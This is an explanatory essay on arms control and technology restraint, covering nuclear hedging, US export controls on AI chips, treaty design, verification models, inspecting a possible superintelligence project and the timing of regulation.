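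South Korea in 1976 and Taiwan in 1988 stopped nuclear programmes that had not yet produced a weapon, so these are cases of abandoning. It is less clear how far they count as self-restraint. Both governments signed the decisions and went without the bomb, but the United States had blocked part of the means and threatened severe consequences if they continued. South Korea still had a choice, though an unpleasant one. Taiwan, which also lost its reactor, had less choice.

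Ariel Levite, who later became a senior official at Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, developed the concepts of nuclear reversal and nuclear hedging. In nuclear reversal, a state starts pursuing the bomb and then turns back, though it may not give up the ambition entirely. Nuclear hedging lies between pursuing the bomb and giving it up, with the state keeping the ability to build one fairly quickly but not building it. In *Never Say Never Again*, Levite credits the United States with much of the restraint since the 1960s, because it created a political climate in which states saw reasons to hold back. He also warns that some of these states may change their minds.

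Taiwan's 1976 promise looks more like hedging, or perhaps concealment, than reversal. South Korea is harder to classify. In 2004 it told international inspectors that its scientists had secretly separated a tiny quantity of plutonium in 1982. The work could have been a remnant of the old programme, a hedge or simply scientists' curiosity.

Levite later became more doubtful about how well outsiders can tell these apart. *Nuclear Hedging and Latency* (Levite 2019) argues that analysts and intelligence agencies have often overestimated governments' determination to build the bomb. If they made this mistake about Seoul or Taipei, American pressure prevented less than it appears to have. The best evidence would be records from before the American threats that show whether the leaders had decided to build a weapon or only to have the option of building one. The United States later sought to remove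 the option too. *Persuading countries to forgo nuclear fuel making* (Cleary) describes a civil nuclear agreement that required Taiwan to forswear making nuclear fuel at all.

### How export control works

Most denial takes the form of export control, which has four steps:

1. **Control list.** A government lists the goods, software and know-how that it wants to control, usually by technical characteristics such as speed or purity. Exporters check their products against the list.
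2. **Licence.** If the list covers the product for that destination, the exporter applies for permission. Officials look at the product, the buyer and the stated purpose, then approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions.
3. **End-use check.** The exporter or an official confirms that the buyer is real and will use the product as promised. Officials sometimes visit after delivery to see whether it is still there.
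4. **Re-export rule.** The buyer needs permission from the original supplier's government to pass the product on to another country. The United States also applies this to some goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

People can evade the controls at any of these steps. A manufacturer can redesign a product to fall just below the limits on the list. A buyer can set up a front company to get the licence, move the goods after the inspector has left, or ship them through a third country that does little to enforce the re-export rule.

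### AI chips since October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips, and equipment for making them, to China. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that in technologies of this kind the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". The controls were therefore meant to widen the gap between the two countries, and did not require American companies to slow their own development.

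The first version of the list covered chips based on both their calculating speed and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading manufacturer, slowed the exchange of data and legally sold the modified chips to China. The department changed the list in October 2023 to cover them, and Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20.

The second Trump administration has changed direction several times. It stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In May 2025 it withdrew a rule from Biden's last days in office that would have extended licensing to most of the world. On 8 December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The same day, prosecutors announced they had broken up a network that had smuggled or tried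 to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, including H200s. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to review H200 licences case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The policy for that class of chip thus moved from denial to restriction, while sales of Nvidia's newest chips to China remained barred.

The controls may slow AI development in China, but they probably do little to slow it worldwide. Demand for these chips has exceeded supply, so chips that don't go to China go to data centres elsewhere. The controls would reduce the total supply only if losing Chinese customers led manufacturers to invest less.

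The controls seem to have delayed China somewhat. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that its problem was a shortage of advanced chips, not of money. But later that year DeepSeek trained a strong model, V3, on about 2,000 chips that Nvidia had modified for the Chinese market. This suggests that the first control list was badly drafted and that DeepSeek was good at saving computation. It is weaker evidence that the controls failed, though people have cited it as proof of that.

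Denial has also encouraged domestic production, as it may have done in Pakistan. Huawei and other Chinese companies are developing AI chips, and the Chinese government has discouraged companies from relying on Nvidia. China would have wanted its own chips anyway, so the controls are not the only cause, but they gave Chinese developers a reason to buy domestic chips that were worse than foreign ones. Smuggling would also make a later agreement to limit AI harder to enforce, because nobody could trace the smuggled chips.

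### Training on a rival's answers

Capability can cross borders through distillation as well as through chips. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

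Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competitors. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique. Its importance is also disputed. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed US official as saying that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Neither side is neutral, and American officials have a reason to prefer an explanation in which their chip controls worked but Chinese developers found a way around them.

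A company can limit distillation by blocking suspicious accounts, but it cannot stop it completely while it sells answers to the public. This makes model outputs much harder to deny to others than chips. But developers who rely on distillation need a stronger model to copy. If the leading companies held back their own development, they would also slow these developers, though not those who can make advances of their own.

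### Making self-restraint believable

A leading state that keeps a technology and denies it to its rivals gives them reason to fear what it will do with its lead. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could reassure its rivals. In their scenario, the United States develops AI powerful enough to threaten the survival of other states, and a rival considers attacking first. They use "restraint" to mean a decision not to threaten another state's existence with that advantage. The United States would still build the AI, so this restraint applies at the stage of use.

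Words alone would be too cheap to convince anyone. Patell and Guest therefore consider costly signals, which are actions that a state with bad intentions would find expensive. They discuss four kinds:

- **Tying hands:** a cost that the state pays only if it breaks its promise, such as damage to its reputation.
- **Sunk costs:** a cost that it pays now, whatever it does later.
- **Instalment costs:** a cost that it pays in the future, again whatever it does.
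- **Reducible costs:** a cost that it pays now and can recover by keeping its promise.

A simple version of their model shows why the differences matter. Let *V* be what an aggressive state would gain by using its advantage, and *m* the cost of the signal. If the state has tied its hands, it gets *V* − *m* by breaking its promise and 0 by keeping it, so it keeps the promise only if *m* is at least *V*. If *m* is a sunk cost, the state gets *V* − *m* by breaking the promise and −*m* by keeping it. It bears the cost either way, so it breaks the promise whenever *V* is above zero. Instalment costs fail for the same reason. A fully refundable deposit works like tied hands, with the advantage that a state that breaks its promise loses something more tangible than its reputation.

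In the basic model, a restrained state and an aggressive one both make the promise if the penalty is large enough. The rival never learns which kind of state it faces, but it does not attack because the penalty would deter either kind from breaking the promise.

The difficulty is the size of *V*, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. A penalty that looks enormous today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant country might not care what other countries think. There is also a "type-shift" problem, because leaders change, and those who stay may change their intentions once they have overwhelming power.

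Foreclosure guarantees avoid this calculation by making the threatening action difficult or impossible. The United States might, for instance, build AI systems that lack the ability to design certain weapons, or that refuse to do so even when the government asks. Patell and Guest acknowledge that developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and that a rival would have to verify that the systems it knows about have these limits and that no secret ones exist. They also note that ordinary research with AI could produce a dangerous weapon anyway, and that a safe system might help build a successor without the same limits.

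Their more practical suggestions include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave, and giving Congress more say over first strikes and covert action. Even these could backfire, because new rules for secret AI weapons might lead a rival to believe that such weapons were close.

They also propose an escrow, in which the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. This is one of the few penalties that could grow with the value of AI, though a powerful enough country might take the chips back by force.

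Patell and Guest accept that these measures would probably not fully reassure a rival that was certain of both American dominance and American hostility. They think real rivals will be less sure, so a modest increase in confidence could be enough to prevent an attack. This is plausible, but export controls make reassurance harder. The more successfully the United States denies chips to China, the larger its lead and *V* become, and the more it must put at risk before China has reason to believe its promise.

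## Which act to forbid: development, possession, deployment or use

Patell and Guest looked for ways the United States could assure rivals that it would not use powerful AI against them. Such a promise is hard to believe, because a state that promises only not to use a weapon can still build, store and deploy it. A promise not to build the weapon would be more reassuring, but rivals would need much more access to check it. Anyone drafting a ban therefore has to choose which act to forbid.

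### Seven treaties compared

Governments have imposed bans at almost every stage from a weapon's development to its use. In this table, a dash means that the treaty does not name the act.

| Treaty | Development | Testing | Production and stockpiling | Transfer | Deployment | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 (gas and germ weapons) | – | – | – | – | – | Banned |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | – | Banned on the Moon and other celestial bodies | – | – | Weapons of mass destruction banned in space | – |
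| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Banned | – | Banned | Banned | – | – |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Banned | – | Banned | Banned | – | Banned |
| Blinding-laser protocol, 1995 | – | – | – | Banned | – | Banned |
| Comprehensive test-ban treaty, 1996 (never in force) | – | All nuclear explosions banned | – | – | – | – |
| New START, 2011 to 2026 (United States and Russia) | – | – | – | – | Limited to 1,550 nuclear warheads each | – |

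The Biological Weapons Convention does not explicitly ban the use of biological weapons because the Geneva Protocol already covered it. Scharre and Lamberth list use among the acts the convention bans. Its members also interpret it that way, although its text does not say so.

The Geneva Protocol left gas stockpiles legal, and its early members relied on them. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that the protocol would no longer bind them if another country broke it. They needed the stockpiles because they meant to deter gas attacks by threatening to reply in kind.

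The Outer Space Treaty lets a state build a nuclear weapon and a rocket that could carry it into orbit, as long as the state doesn't place the weapon in orbit. New START let the United States and Russia keep large nuclear forces and capped only the number of weapons. It expired in February 2026, as Fujimoto and Benz note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

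### One weapon under four bans

Suppose engineers need four years to develop a lorry-mounted laser that can burn out satellites, and a factory needs a year to build the first batch. Crews then need a week to drive the lorries into position and a few seconds to fire. Each ban below covers one act and every act after it.

| Ban on | What stays legal | What an inspector must see | Time from first breach to first shot |
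|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Research on lasers, and civilian lasers such as those that track space debris | Laboratories, design offices and test ranges | About five years |
| Possession | A finished design with tested parts | Factories and depots | About a year |
| Deployment | Any number of lasers in storage | Depot gates and firing positions | A week |
| Use | Lasers in position with trained crews | Nothing beforehand; afterwards, who fired | Seconds |

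The differences in the last column greatly affect the chance of detecting a breach before the first shot. If monitors had a 10 per cent chance of noticing a breach in any given month, they would have a 99.8 per cent chance of noticing forbidden development in time, a 72 per cent chance for forbidden production and less than a 3 per cent chance for forbidden deployment. Monitors of a ban on development would need a monthly chance of only about 2 per cent to reach the same 72 per cent.

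In practice the monthly chance of detection would differ between acts, because a design office is easier to hide than a factory and satellites can photograph lorries. Warning is also useful only if other states can act on it, such as by moving their satellites or building a weapon of their own.

An earlier act can be easier to police than a later one, and the best act to forbid is a slow, visible step that nobody can skip. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) compares a ban on producing the uranium or plutonium for a nuclear bomb with a ban on turning that material into a weapon. Production comes first, but it is easier to police because it is slow, takes place in a few large plants and is hard to disguise. Making the weapon is quick, small-scale work that a state could do on any of its military bases and pass off as testing ordinary explosives.

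### Why research is usually exempt

Scharre and Lamberth's 44-row table summarising the history of arms control does not list research as a forbidden act in any row. The treaties of 1868 to 1936 restricted what armed forces could build and how they could use it. As Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, those treaties did not try to stop the spread of chemistry or the internal combustion engine.

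One reason for a treaty to exempt research is that the same work often serves both permitted and forbidden purposes. Someone developing a vaccine and someone developing a germ weapon both need to know how a microbe infects people, and often only their intentions differ. To learn their intentions, an inspector would have to read notebooks and question scientists, often in buildings that hold other secrets. Research is also the stage furthest from a finished weapon, so exempting it gives up less warning than exempting a later stage.

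An episode at CERN, the European physics laboratory, shows how far a ban on research might have to reach. *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* (Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues, 2008) recounts that an Iraqi engineer came to the laboratory in 1979 and asked how physicists had built a large magnet for an experiment. Such magnets can also separate the kind of uranium needed for bombs. Gsponer, who worked on the experiment, guessed the purpose and later tried in vain to raise the alarm. The colleague who had answered the engineer's questions saw nothing wrong, because the information was already published. Iraq did build magnetic separators, but with a different magnet design, so CERN's help may have mattered little.

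Research is usually exempt from bans, but the UN Security Council restricted it in Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the facilities for researching them. Resolution 707 then required it to halt all nuclear activities except the use of radioactive isotopes in medicine, farming and industry. Erkman and colleagues call these rules a unique legal precedent because they were the first to define which nuclear activities are prone to lead to weapons.

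The Council could demand this because Iraq had just lost a war. Members of Africa's nuclear-weapon-free zone voluntarily accepted a ban on research into nuclear explosives, but few of them had any such research to give up.

### Desirability and feasibility

Scharre and Lamberth argue that a ban's success depends on whether states want it (desirability) and whether they can keep it (feasibility).

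Desirability is a weapon's military value set against its "perceived horribleness", which includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians and the risk of upsetting the political order. Military value usually matters most. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than gas, but the states that have them think nothing else can replace them, so the ban on gas has gone much further than any ban on nuclear weapons. Gas still has military value, because the threat alone makes enemy soldiers fight in masks, which slows them down and spoils their aim. States gave it up partly because they feared their enemies would use it too.

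Whether a ban is feasible depends on how clear the rule is, whether armed forces can follow it, whether other states can check compliance, and how few states have to agree. "No gas" is as clear as a rule can be. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, has a more complicated definition. It exempts a weapon that holds fewer than ten small bombs if each one is above a minimum weight, aims at a single target and can disable itself. Australia made sure the definition excluded an anti-tank shell it wanted to keep.

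Whether a ban is legally binding seems to matter little. States broke binding treaties on gas in the First World War and on bombing undefended cities in the Second, while the United States and the Soviet Union refrained from deploying neutron bombs without any agreement. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Fear of retaliation does not protect victims who cannot retaliate, as when the Syrian government gassed its own people.

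The weak part of this theory is desirability, because researchers can easily conclude that a weapon had little value just because states gave it up. A fair test would rate each weapon's military value using documents written before anyone knew whether the ban would hold.

Scharre and Lamberth's table can also be sorted by the act each measure forbade. The outcomes below are theirs, but measures they call short-lived are counted as lapsed.

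| Act forbidden or limited | Mostly held | Held, then lapsed | Mixed | Failed | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All use | 9 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Some uses only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Deployment | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Development, production or possession | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Testing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Numbers or ownership | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spread to other states | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
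| Ban that no state ratified (submarines) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Bans on development, production or possession did best, mostly holding in seven of eight cases. Total bans on use mostly held in nine of the thirteen cases with a known outcome, while none of the three rules that allowed some uses did.

These figures do not show that a ban on possession would work for the next weapon. States choose what to ban, and they are more willing to give up a weapon completely if they can do without it. Nearly all the cases are measures that states adopted or observed, so proposals that failed in negotiation are missing. Some treaties appear in more than one row, and one row combines six treaties on nuclear tests. The outcomes are recorded as of 2022. The only limit on numbers that had held by then was the series of American and Russian treaties ending with New START, which has since expired.

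### How much an inspector may see

Coe and Vaynman note that two states that both build up their forces often end up no safer than before, so they would do better to agree on limits in advance and save the money. Many scholars say that states don't do this because they fear secret cheating. But a state could remove its rival's fear by letting inspectors go anywhere, so Coe and Vaynman ask why it refuses.

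Their model has two states, one that might arm and one that watches. In each period, the watching state either makes an offer over whatever they are disputing or takes a costly step, such as attacking or building weapons of its own. If it makes an offer, the other state decides whether to let in inspectors, whether to accept the offer and whether to arm in secret. With a few symbols simplified, a deal can deter secret arming if

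*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that secret work produces the weapon in a given period, and *τ* is the chance of detecting work that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war, *G* is what the cheat would gain from having the weapon, and *k* is the cost of the work. *δ*, slightly below 1, discounts later gains slightly. The left side is the most the cheat can expect to lose by being found out, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

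If *λ* is 0.1, *S* is 10, *k* is 0.5 and *G* is 30, then *τ* must be at least 17 per cent, ignoring *δ*. If the weapon is worth twice as much to the cheat (*G* is 60), *τ* must be at least 50 per cent. This is why Coe and Vaynman think a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero. One extra bomb matters far less when both sides have a hundred than when neither has any.

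In the model, inspection also has an upper limit. Inspectors learn things unrelated to the treaty, such as where a base is vulnerable. If they would learn too much, the inspecting state would gain more by attacking than by keeping the deal, so the inspected state will not let them in. If this limit were 40 per cent in the example, the states could agree to ban the less valuable weapon but not the more valuable one. If inspectors could learn only whether the state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however valuable the weapon.

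Coe and Vaynman test the model on three periods. The first is Iraq between 1990 and 2003. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office. That office had hidden the weapons work, but it also protected Saddam. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

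Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could monitor compliance. A state could convert civilian aircraft or call up conscripts much faster, so limits on these forces would have required inspectors. The British Admiralty objected that inspectors might discover that some stocks had fallen to "a dangerously low level", and France would then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

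Cold War talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but a similar agreement succeeded in 1972, once satellites made it possible to count missile silos. Smaller missiles on mobile launchers were harder to count. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting them anywhere and at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspections on the same terms. The 1987 treaty allowed much narrower inspections. Fujimoto and Benz describe one of the devices that made these possible. It measured neutrons from the warheads, so inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from the outside.

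The Iraqi evidence is unusually good, because American forces captured recordings of Saddam discussing the danger with his officials. But Iraq also planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended, which gave it another reason to keep inspectors at a distance. Coe and Vaynman therefore probably overstate the case in saying that, without the threat to the regime, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections. They also note that the arms races in their three periods account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This makes the cases important, but it doesn't mean that fear of inspectors caused all of that spending.

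### Telling weapons from civilian machines

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes two properties of a technology that affect how much inspectors need to see and how much else they will learn. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military versions from civilian ones, based on their appearance, how people develop and deploy them, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need more access when military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

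Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry them. Some changed over time, which gave 29 episodes:

| Military version easy to tell apart? | Widely used? | Episodes | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 2 | Long-range rockets from 1970, spacecraft before 1970 | Agreements with few obstacles |
| No | No | 6 | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons, early rockets | Agreements on some, with intrusive inspections or a narrow scope |
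| Yes | Yes | 16 | Warships, aircraft, tanks | Many agreements, relying on spying or restricted inspections |
| No | Yes | 5 | Cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, spacecraft since 1970 | One agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections |

A technology can move from the easiest group to the hardest, as spacecraft did. When states agreed in 1967 not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, satellites did a few specialised jobs and American intelligence could tell what most Soviet ones were for. By the late 1970s, civilian spacecraft could dock with satellites to repair them, and the same manoeuvre could destroy one. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. The US government refused, but could not think of a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. It also told Congress in 1984 that inspections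 would put sensitive information at risk. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, because enrichment plants can serve both reactors and bombs, but nuclear technology is isolated from most other activities. In 1967, West Germany worried that Soviet inspectors would steal its civilian nuclear secrets, but not that they would learn about its tanks or aircraft, and it eventually accepted inspections.

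The two studies, which share an author, explain the missile agreement of 1972 differently. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that American satellites had already found the main Soviet launch sites by 1962, but the photographs were ambiguous because military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch pads. Agreement became possible when the Soviet Union moved its missiles into silos and built larger rockets for space. The satellites and the silos were probably both necessary, since nobody could have counted the silos without satellites.

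Vaynman and Volpe classified each technology themselves, already knowing how the negotiations had ended. Only two episodes fall into the easiest group, too few to prove much. The failures in the hardest group are more convincing, because the negotiators on anti-satellite weapons gave the same reasons at the time as Vaynman and Volpe do.

### Are early bans safer, and use bans easier to keep?

These theories help to settle a common disagreement over whether to forbid an early act, such as development or production, or only use. Some people favour forbidding an early act because a state that has no weapon cannot use it in a crisis. Scharre and Lamberth lean this way, and think restraint on gas, submarines and bombing might have been easier if armies and navies had not owned the weapons when war began. Others favour forbidding only use, because this restricts states less and needs no inspectors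 in peacetime.

The Soviet biological programme is the strongest case against relying on early bans. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly expanded its work on germ weapons until the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme only in 1992.

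A five-year warning is useful only if someone can detect the violation, and the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. Biotechnology was also the hardest kind of technology to inspect, because a plant that grows microbes for vaccines can grow them for weapons. The Soviet Union broke the ban on developing germ weapons but apparently kept the ban on using them, since it is not known to have used them in war. It may have held back for the same reasons it did not use nuclear weapons, whose use no treaty forbade.

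Submarine warfare is the strongest case against relying on use bans. The rules let submarines attack merchant ships only after surfacing, giving a warning and taking the crew to safety. Germany tried to comply early in the First World War, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable to even a lightly armed merchant ship and had little room for another crew, so Germany gave up the rules. Governments restated them in 1930 and 1936, but navies abandoned them again in the Second World War.

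The failure of rules limiting how submarines could attack merchant ships is weaker evidence against total bans on use. Navies had built submarines and trained crews to sink ships, and a captain who followed the rules risked his submarine. A ban on all submarine attacks on merchant ships would at least have been clear, although Germany and Britain would have had strong reasons to break it because both depended on the war at sea.

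The 1997 landmine treaty bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of mines designed to be set off by a person. By 2022 it had 164 members, and states had removed or destroyed more than 53 million mines since signing it. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Scharre and Lamberth wrote in 2022 that countries near Russia might regret giving up a useful weapon. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Ukraine, which cannot leave while it is at war, declared the treaty suspended.

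The withdrawals show that a ban on possession can be harder for states to keep to than a ban on use. Under a ban on use alone, Finland could have stored its mines and remained a member until it needed them. Because it had destroyed them, it had to decide years ahead whether it might want mines again. But the broad ban also gave everyone advance warning, as its supporters had hoped, because the departing states had to give six months' notice and those with no stocks then had to buy or make new mines.

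A ban on an early step, such as development or possession, is safer when outsiders can see the forbidden act. A ban on use is easier to keep when it is total and commanders do not expect the weapon to bring victory. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans both the early steps and use, so a state that wants to use gas must first hide a factory or a stockpile from inspectors.

### Could inspectors find a superintelligence project?

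Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the hardest group, because military and civilian systems can run on similar software and both will be widespread. They suggest that states govern how they use AI instead of what they build, although this means responding to a violation only after the damage is done. Fujimoto and Benz add that missile inspectors can rely on physical measurements, while there is no accepted way to measure what harm an AI system might do.

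In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that AI in general is probably beyond arms control, but make an exception for superintelligence. They argue that a project to build it would need the largest data centres, with chips that outsiders could identify, so satellites could find it. Since nobody would be using the system yet, it would not be part of the economy or the armed forces. A state could protect its secrets by keeping those data centres separate from the ones that run its military AI. If they are right, superintelligence belongs with missiles in silos, in the group that is easiest to control.

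They also think inspections would not need to be very good. In their model, two states each get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* can expect 10*p* from holding back and 1 + *p* from racing, so it should hold back if *p* is above one in nine. This is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to.

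The result depends on setting the value of winning alone at 2. Katzke and Futerman set it low because they expect even the winner of a race to risk war, loss of control over the AI and the end of democracy at home. A government that trusted its engineers and set the value at 12 would want to race whatever its rival did, so confidence in the rival would not be enough to stop it. Inspections would then have to be good enough to deter cheating, as in Coe and Vaynman's model.

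The weak point is that the project may not stay so large, as Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote. If developers learn to spread training across many sites, or to train with far fewer chips, the project will be much harder to distinguish from ordinary AI work. At the pace of efficiency gains Epoch AI estimated, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 12,500 in two years. Many more data centres would then be large enough to hide it.

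The leading companies also develop their most advanced systems as commercial products, in data centres that serve ordinary customers. An inspector could see that such a data centre exists but would have to look inside to learn what it was training, and states have refused that kind of access for satellites. Building an enormous data centre is slow and visible, much like producing uranium for a bomb, but it is a good act to forbid only while developers cannot build advanced systems without one.

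## When to restrain: before invention, before deployment or after use

A ban on building enormous AI data centres would be easier to enforce now than after developers have learned to do without them. But waiting would show more clearly whether advanced AI is dangerous enough to need a ban. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in a 1980 book. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know the harms, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

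A technology becomes harder to control as people build factories, infrastructure and careers around it. These investments can also make the technology seem necessary. In the energy industry, for example, planners may expect high demand and build extra power stations to be safe. Consumers then use more energy because more is available, and the forecast comes true.

Collingridge advised choosing technologies that people can correct cheaply and keeping several options open. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. He treated long construction times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure as warning signs, and found them in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. Many small power plants may produce electricity less cheaply than a few large ones, but a mistake with one small plant costs much less. Genus and Stirling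 point out that he did not explain how to decide who is affected by a technology, or how those people could gain influence over it.

The dilemma is often less severe than it sounds. Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, points out that a new technology can cause harm in a familiar way. A new kind of engine, for example, may emit pollutants that scientists have studied for decades, so regulators can predict much of the damage. Regulators can also keep strong control when knowledge of the risks is limited. Civil aviation has few operators, and nearly everyone wants strict safety rules. The hardest environmental cases have been those in which scientists discovered that a widely used product did harm in a previously unknown way.

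### What acting at each point requires

People can restrain a technology before anyone invents it, before it goes into general use, or afterwards. Acting later requires less foresight, but by then more people usually have something to lose.

| Point | Case for acting then | Foresight | Proof | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before invention | Nobody depends on the technology, and nobody can release it | Both the harm and the research that would lead to it | Theory and comparison with similar things, since there is nothing to test | Little, beyond other work for researchers; nobody can identify those who lose future benefits |
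| Before deployment | People can test it while few depend on it | How it will behave at full scale | Trials and prototypes | Developers may have spent heavily |
| After use | People can measure the harm | Whether substitutes will work | Observed damage, though its cause may be disputed | Owners, workers, users and poorer countries may all need help |

The case for acting before invention is strongest when a single release could be irreversible, as with mirror bacteria. Parson gives another example, gene-editing kits, which already sold for about $200 when he wrote. Once thousands of hobbyists can alter microbes at home, he thinks society has only two broad options, to control earlier stages of research or to hope for the best.

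Parson accepts that early controls would rest on weak evidence. Regulators would therefore need the power to tighten, loosen or redirect the controls as they learned more, and he would give more of that power to technical experts. This would make the controls easier to correct, but would also take some decisions away from elected politicians.

### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study how a regulator should act when people can learn about a technology both by using it and by waiting. In their model, a technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. A firm decides at each date how far to scale it up, but cannot scale it back down.

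Learning by doing is risky because, if the technology turns out to be bad, society is stuck with whatever the firm has already built. Learning by waiting is safer, since some side effects take time to appear, but it delays the benefits of a good technology. Going slowly makes it possible to stop while little has been built if evidence of harm appears.

The firm is willing to take more risk than society is, because it does not bear all the harm or because it receives an unusually large share of the gains. It may also know more than the regulator. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may scale the technology by each date. The regulator sets the cap where she would stop if she ran the technology herself, and adjusts it as she learns. The firm pays no tax below the cap and may not exceed it.

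They prove two theorems about this policy:

- **It gives the best guarantee.** No other policy gives society a better result in the worst case, whatever the firm knows privately and however willing it is to gamble.
- **It is the only such policy that lasts.** If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, every other policy with the same guarantee would at some point give the regulator a reason to replace it. A speed limit therefore does not depend on a government binding itself in advance.

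The guarantee holds whether or not the firm goes as fast as the cap allows. If it does, society gets what the regulator would have chosen. If it goes more slowly, it must have learned something worrying, and because the firm is more willing to take risks than society is, that news should worry society too.

### When waiting pays

A two-year example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the way people learn. Suppose a technology in full use is worth 10 a year to society if it is good and −20 a year if it is bad, and the chance that it is bad is 30 per cent. Nobody can withdraw it once it is in use. Full use from the start is then worth, on average,

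2 × (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20) = 2

If a year of waiting reveals whether the technology is good, society can choose to use it in the second year only if it is. The expected value of waiting is then 0.7 × 10 = 7, so waiting is worthwhile. If only use can reveal whether the technology is good, society will know no more after a year of waiting. It will face the same gamble with one year of benefits left, which has an expected value of 1, so waiting is not worthwhile.

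A speed limit allows a third choice, such as starting at one-tenth of full scale. The expected value in the first year is 0.1. In the second year, society expands the technology to full scale if it is good and is left with a tenth of it if it is bad, so the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4.

| Choice in the first year | If waiting reveals the truth | If only use reveals it |
|---|---|---|
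| Full use | 2 | 2 |
| No use | 7 | 1 |
| One-tenth of full use | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Starting small is nearly as good as waiting in one case and much better in the other, so it is a sensible choice for a regulator who does not know how the evidence will arrive.

Waiting is also the worse choice when the technology is very likely to be good. If the chance of harm is 10 per cent, full use from the start is worth 14 and waiting is worth at most 9. The two are equal when the chance of harm is 20 per cent. The case for waiting also depends on irreversibility. If society could withdraw a bad technology after the first year, full use from the start would be worth 8 even with a 30 per cent chance of harm, which is better than waiting.

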